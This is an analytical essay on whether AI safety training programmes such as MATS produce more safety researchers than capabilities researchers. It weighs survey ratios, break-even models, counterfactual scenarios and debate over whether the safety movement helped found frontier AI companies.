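| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 respondents | 1 in capabilities (1.4%) | 35, or 56 with independent researchers |
| MATS extension, late 2024 | 18 respondents | 1 in a technical job at a frontier company (6%) | 11 |
| Clay's profiles | 647 people from nine programmes | About 30 at frontier companies (4.5%) | About 18 |
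| MATS longitudinal data | Not stated | Perhaps 10% in capabilities | 8 |

Timing may explain part of the difference, since longitudinal data also include later job changes. The 8:1 ratio seems to cover only people with jobs, so it probably leaves out independent researchers.

The 8:1 ratio is probably the best estimate for MATS, because the person who gave it had access to the data and no obvious reason to make the result look worse. But nobody outside MATS can check it, and it may not apply to ARENA or SPAR, which have published no comparable figures.

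### Why people worry

One reader of Bergal's essay was concerned that training creates "pipelines into AI capabilities work", but didn't know how large the effect was. It could be large, because fellowships choose people with unusual technical ability, teach them to run experiments on language models and introduce them to staff at frontier AI companies. The graduates then compete for a few hundred research posts a year, while frontier AI companies have been growing two- or threefold a year, according to *AI safety undervalues founders*. Even a programme that selects applicants for their motives can't control which employers have vacancies when they finish.

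Oliver Habryka's criticism would apply even if no graduate took a capabilities role. He thinks some programmes are predictably very good for the world and others predictably very bad. He says that, roughly, he tells them apart by whether they mostly send people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, rather than to places that reward them for helping others understand what is happening.

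Some of the careers in Bergal's essay show how this test differs from a survey. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance and nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street. After contact with a student group, careers advice and several internships, he joined Anthropic, and he now works at Google DeepMind on understanding what happens inside models. Gabriel Wu directed Harvard's AI safety student group and joined OpenAI's alignment staff. Both have safety roles and would count as successes in any survey, but Habryka's test also depends on what their employers reward. Rachel Weinberg, who decided against research and now works at the AI Futures Project, would pass it more easily.

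The test is useful because a company's incentives can persist after an employee's good intentions fade. But it's a poor way to judge an individual job, because someone who finds a dangerous flaw in a model has done something valuable even if their employer cares more about selling the model.

### MATS's defence

Ryan Kidd, the co-director of MATS, answered an earlier version of this criticism in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023). He pointed out that the typical fellow was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and that only 10% were undergraduates. He therefore thought most fellows would have ended up working in AI even without MATS.

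He also described deliberate barriers. MATS paid much less than an industry internship, expected applicants to know the material of an introductory safety course, and asked them difficult questions about AI safety. It advertised mainly by word of mouth and on forums, job boards and chat groups that people worried about AI already used.

Finally, Kidd argued that MATS would do good even if some fellows went into capabilities. He thought the good done by one more fellow in safety would outweigh the harm done by five to ten more typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers work on things that have little effect on AI risk, such as image generation, and safety has more easy problems left to solve. He also thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five capabilities researchers.

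The 8:1 ratio suggests he was too optimistic about the last point. MATS's first four cohorts had about 157 alumni, or 39 per cohort, and 10% of 39 is about four people. Cohorts have grown since then, so the same share of a programme that makes 120 offers would be about 12 people.

The barriers may also have weakened. By 2023 MATS had begun to advertise on Twitter and on a popular science communicator's YouTube and TikTok channels, though Kidd had not yet seen many applicants from these. By January 2026 it was sponsoring a technology podcast, and the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* promoted the fellowship to "AI builders". These people are less likely than forum readers to arrive with a settled commitment to safety, though reaching them makes sense if MATS wants to draw them away from capabilities work. MATS also accepts only around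 4% of applicants, so a place there now impresses employers of every kind.

His argument that fellows were already heading into AI is stronger when applied to computer scientists than to physicists and mathematicians, many of whom could have gone into finance or stayed at a university.

### The break-even point

In a simple model, a programme sends *s* people into safety and *c* people into capabilities. Each year, each safety worker does an amount of good *g* and each capabilities worker does an amount of harm *h*. The programme does more good than harm if *sg* is greater than *ch*, or equivalently if *s*/*c* is greater than *h*/*g*.

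If training sends eight people into safety for every one it sends into capabilities, it is harmful only if one capabilities worker does more than eight times as much harm as one safety worker does good. Kidd's 2023 figures put the ratio of harm to good (*h*/*g*) at between 0.1 and 0.2, so 8:1 would be at least 40 times the ratio needed to break even. The person who gave the 8:1 figure now thinks one new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, though 10 would not be "crazy". With 100, *h*/*g* is 0.01 and 8:1 is 800 times the break-even ratio. A programme could then send 99 people into capabilities for every one it sent into safety and still do slightly more good than harm.

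The comment doesn't explain where 100 comes from, but a rough argument supports 10. On the earlier estimate, a year of work by one of 6,000 capabilities researchers took a combined tenth of a year from 600 safety researchers. More generally, *h*/*g* is the size of the safety field divided by the size of the capabilities field, so if the capabilities field is ten times larger, the ratio is 0.1. It would be 0.01 if only about a tenth of capabilities work mattered, which is close to Kidd's point about image generation.

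Both of his estimates, and the one in the comment, are for typical capabilities researchers, but a fellow who joins a frontier company is probably not typical. If her work advances powerful AI ten times as much as the average researcher's, *h*/*g* rises from 0.1 to 1. The 8:1 ratio is still comfortably better than that.

Replaceability could make the result much worse. If hiring one more trainee gives a safety organisation only 5% of a worker, because the runner-up was nearly as good, but gives a fast-growing frontier company half a worker, then *h*/*g* becomes ten times larger. It rises to 1 for the average capabilities researcher and to 10 for someone with ten times the average effect. In the second case, training would do net harm at 8:1.

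These assumptions are pessimistic but not absurd. They are most plausible for another programme that trains junior researchers, and much less so for one that trains people for posts that now stay empty. A frontier company may also have plenty of good applicants for junior jobs, which would reduce the harm.

It is also uncertain how much good the average safety worker does. One person in the discussion thinks that most current alignment research is useless, as is most work in any field, though a few researchers could still do enough good to raise the average. Another predicted that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' ability to do research. If so, their safety research would do little good, but they would presumably be just as unhelpful to a capabilities team. The person who made this prediction accepted that it applies less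 to policy and communications.

### When safety work makes AI more powerful

The 8:1 ratio depends on which jobs MATS counts as safety roles. Critics would count some of them as capabilities roles, which changes the ratio quickly because each reclassified job shrinks one side and enlarges the other. The table starts with 90 people, 80 of them in safety.

| Share of safety jobs reclassified | In safety | In capabilities | Ratio |
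|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 10 | 8:1 |
| 10% | 72 | 18 | 4:1 |
| 25% | 60 | 30 | 2:1 |
| 44% | 45 | 45 | 1:1 |
| 90% | 8 | 82 | About 1:10 |

If one capabilities worker does as much harm as one safety worker does good, training stops being worthwhile when 44% of the safety jobs are really capabilities jobs. If the harm is only a tenth as large, that share rises to about 90%. So someone who thinks training is harmful must believe either that capabilities workers do a lot of harm or that most of what the field calls safety work is really capabilities work.

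Most of the safety workers Clay traced were at nonprofits, so even if every safety job elsewhere were a capabilities job, the ratio of safety to capabilities workers would still be about 1:1. This overcounts capabilities workers, because it includes safety workers at governments and universities.

Kidd has said that "all safety work is capabilities work". In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he compares AI to a plane, with capabilities researchers working on the engine and safety researchers on the steering. Once the plane goes where passengers want, more people buy tickets, which gives the owners a reason to build a faster engine. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped make ChatGPT a success.

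He is evenly split on whether that technique sped up AI unnecessarily. He thinks someone else would soon have invented it, and that interest in ChatGPT helped the safety field grow. Larger models also made new kinds of safety research possible, including much of the work on AI control. He can imagine safety research with no effect on capabilities only in a secret laboratory with enormous resources and completely loyal staff.

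The same job can do both good and harm, so counting it as entirely safety work or entirely capabilities work is crude. Suppose instead that every safety worker also speeds AI up half as much as a capabilities worker does. Eight safety workers and one capabilities worker then do the good of eight safety workers and the harm of five capabilities workers, so training does more good than harm if *h*/*g* is below 1.6. If safety workers speed AI up as much as capabilities workers do, *h*/*g* must be below about 0.9. The rough estimate of 0.1 is well below both limits.

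The model can't be used to answer critics who think that much safety research does no lasting good. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* distinguishes methods that keep today's models under control from methods that would still work on systems far more intelligent than people. Research that produces only the first kind may help companies sell stronger models without solving the problem that matters most. If a company always releases models slightly more powerful than its safety methods can handle, each improvement in those methods leads to a more powerful release, and the company never becomes safer.

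That person no longer believes the most extreme version of this argument but knows people who do. If that version were right, *g* would be zero for most alumni and no ratio of safety to capabilities roles would justify training them. It seems too strong as a general claim, since a company can learn from control methods and tests even if it later needs better ones. But it is a good reason to ask what kind of safety research a programme supports, which you can't learn by counting job titles.

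### What trainees would have done without the programme

The 8:1 ratio describes where alumni are now, but the effect of training is the difference between that and where they would have been without it. If fellows were already heading for AI, as Kidd argues, MATS is responsible for fewer capabilities workers than the ratio suggests. It may even have reduced the total, if the programme draws people out of capabilities.

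The same reasoning also reduces the number of safety workers attributable to the programme. In another comment, Kidd says that without MATS and similar programmes, junior researchers would probably apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. Many of them would presumably have found safety work eventually, as might most of the participants in the 2022 alignment course who already wanted to enter the field when they applied.

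This table shows how much the answer can vary for the same 90 alumni, 80 in safety and 10 in capabilities. The figures for what would have happened without the programme are invented.

| Without the programme | Safety workers added | Capabilities workers added |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in safety, 30 in capabilities, 10 elsewhere | 30 | 20 fewer |
| 75 in safety, 5 in capabilities, 10 elsewhere | 5 | 5 |
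| 78 in safety, 2 in capabilities, 10 elsewhere | 2 | 8 |

All three programmes could truthfully advertise the same 8:1 ratio, but their effects differ. The first reduces capabilities labour, so it does good on both counts. The last adds four capabilities workers for every safety worker, which would still help if *h*/*g* were 0.1 but would do harm if it were above 0.25.

The first case is most plausible for fellows who were already studying machine learning and had no plans to work on safety. The last case might describe a programme that mostly admits people already committed to safety but also teaches a few physicists enough engineering to get a job training models. Comparing applicants on either side of the MATS cut-off would show which case MATS resembles, if the comparison covered both capabilities and safety roles.

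Safety training may also change how people behave in capabilities roles. The reader who defended MATS in the discussion thought that capabilities researchers who understood the risks might be a little more likely to change their minds, but might also use the safety field's technical ideas to build stronger models. The reader guessed that the overall effect was good but gave no evidence. The doubts about influence from inside a company also apply here.

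### Why a better ratio is not enough

The same reader used made-up numbers to argue that even a programme with very poor results could help. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. The reader thought it was much too pessimistic to assume that half the trainees would go into capabilities.

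The figure of 1,000 is about right, since EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* says that more than a thousand people were working full-time on reducing AI risk by 2025. To see the effect of the better ratio, suppose powerful AI requires 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work. With 10,000 capabilities researchers, it arrives in ten years, by which time 1,000 safety researchers have done 10,000 researcher-years of safety work. With 500 more people on each side, it arrives in about nine and a half years, but safety researchers have done over 14,000 researcher-years by then.

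The reader's illustration has some merit, since a better ratio can mean more safety work before powerful AI arrives. But governments have nearly six months less to pass laws, and researchers lose the same amount of time for experiments that must be done in sequence. If making AI safe takes 20,000 researcher-years, neither version of the field finishes in time, and powerful AI arrives sooner in the version with the better ratio.

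The ratio is also too easy to improve. A programme that sent 100 people into safety and 900 into capabilities would still improve it slightly, from 10:1 to 9.9:1. Few donors would want to fund such a programme, because it would bring powerful AI about ten months sooner in return for roughly 1% more safety work.

How fast each workforce grows matters more than either example. If the capabilities workforce doubled in a year, like the slower-growing of the frontier companies Kidd describes, and the safety workforce grew by 25%, the ratio of capabilities to safety workers would worsen from 10:1 to 16:1. Training could have kept the ratio from worsening further, but safety would still be falling behind.

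Counting researchers also assumes they are all equally useful. Five hundred recent graduates with nobody to supervise them don't add half as much to safety as the existing 1,000 researchers.

### Who gets the blame for the AI companies

One person in the discussion argued that the largest harm has already happened. Concern about catastrophic risk, and efforts to get more people to work on it, can loosely be said to have led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies count as results of building up the field, the person wrote, then building it up has probably done much more harm than good, though it isn't clear that they should count.

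Habryka found this conclusion plausible but not obvious. In his view, anyone who counts three AI companies among the harms must count the benefits just as broadly. He would include this community's long public record of taking the danger seriously for altruistic reasons, which makes it one of the few groups people turn to when they want to know what to do about AI. He thinks this benefit may outweigh the harm the companies did by accelerating AI.

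Bergal agrees with much of this. She doubts that a slower start would have given the world much more time to prepare usefully, because without the movement people would have understood the risks less well, though nobody can test this. The safety field grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, and Kidd attributes part of that growth to the companies' products. But if these companies made powerful AI arrive sooner, the years lost are the last ones before it arrives, when the field is largest and has the best models to study.

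People who defend the movement also have to be consistent. If they credit it with Anthropic's safety research and the policies that Anthropic's rivals copied, they can't then say it played no part in the competition that Anthropic joined.

This history is only indirect evidence about present-day training programmes, because all three companies are older than MATS, which began in December 2021, and grew out of a wider movement of writers, donors and researchers. It is relevant mainly because it shows that one person in a count of job titles can have more effect than a hundred others. Bergal similarly lists Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, among the movement's substantial negatives, and warns that building the field can give power to people who make it worse.

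Suppose powerful AI is ten years away, there are 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 800 more. Under the researcher-year model, the larger field could do the original ten years of work in about five and a half years. One graduate would have to start a company that brought powerful AI forward by almost four and a half years to cancel out the other graduates' work. This estimate includes only the amount of safety research, so it understates the harm to anyone who needs the time for other reasons.

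Bergal expects new programmes to speed up AI much less than the movement did in the past, because so many people with no interest in catastrophic risk now put money and effort into AI. This is convincing for most graduates, since one more engineer makes little difference to the industry, but less so for the rare founder or researcher with an idea that others lack. A programme that accepts one applicant in 25 is designed to find exceptional people.
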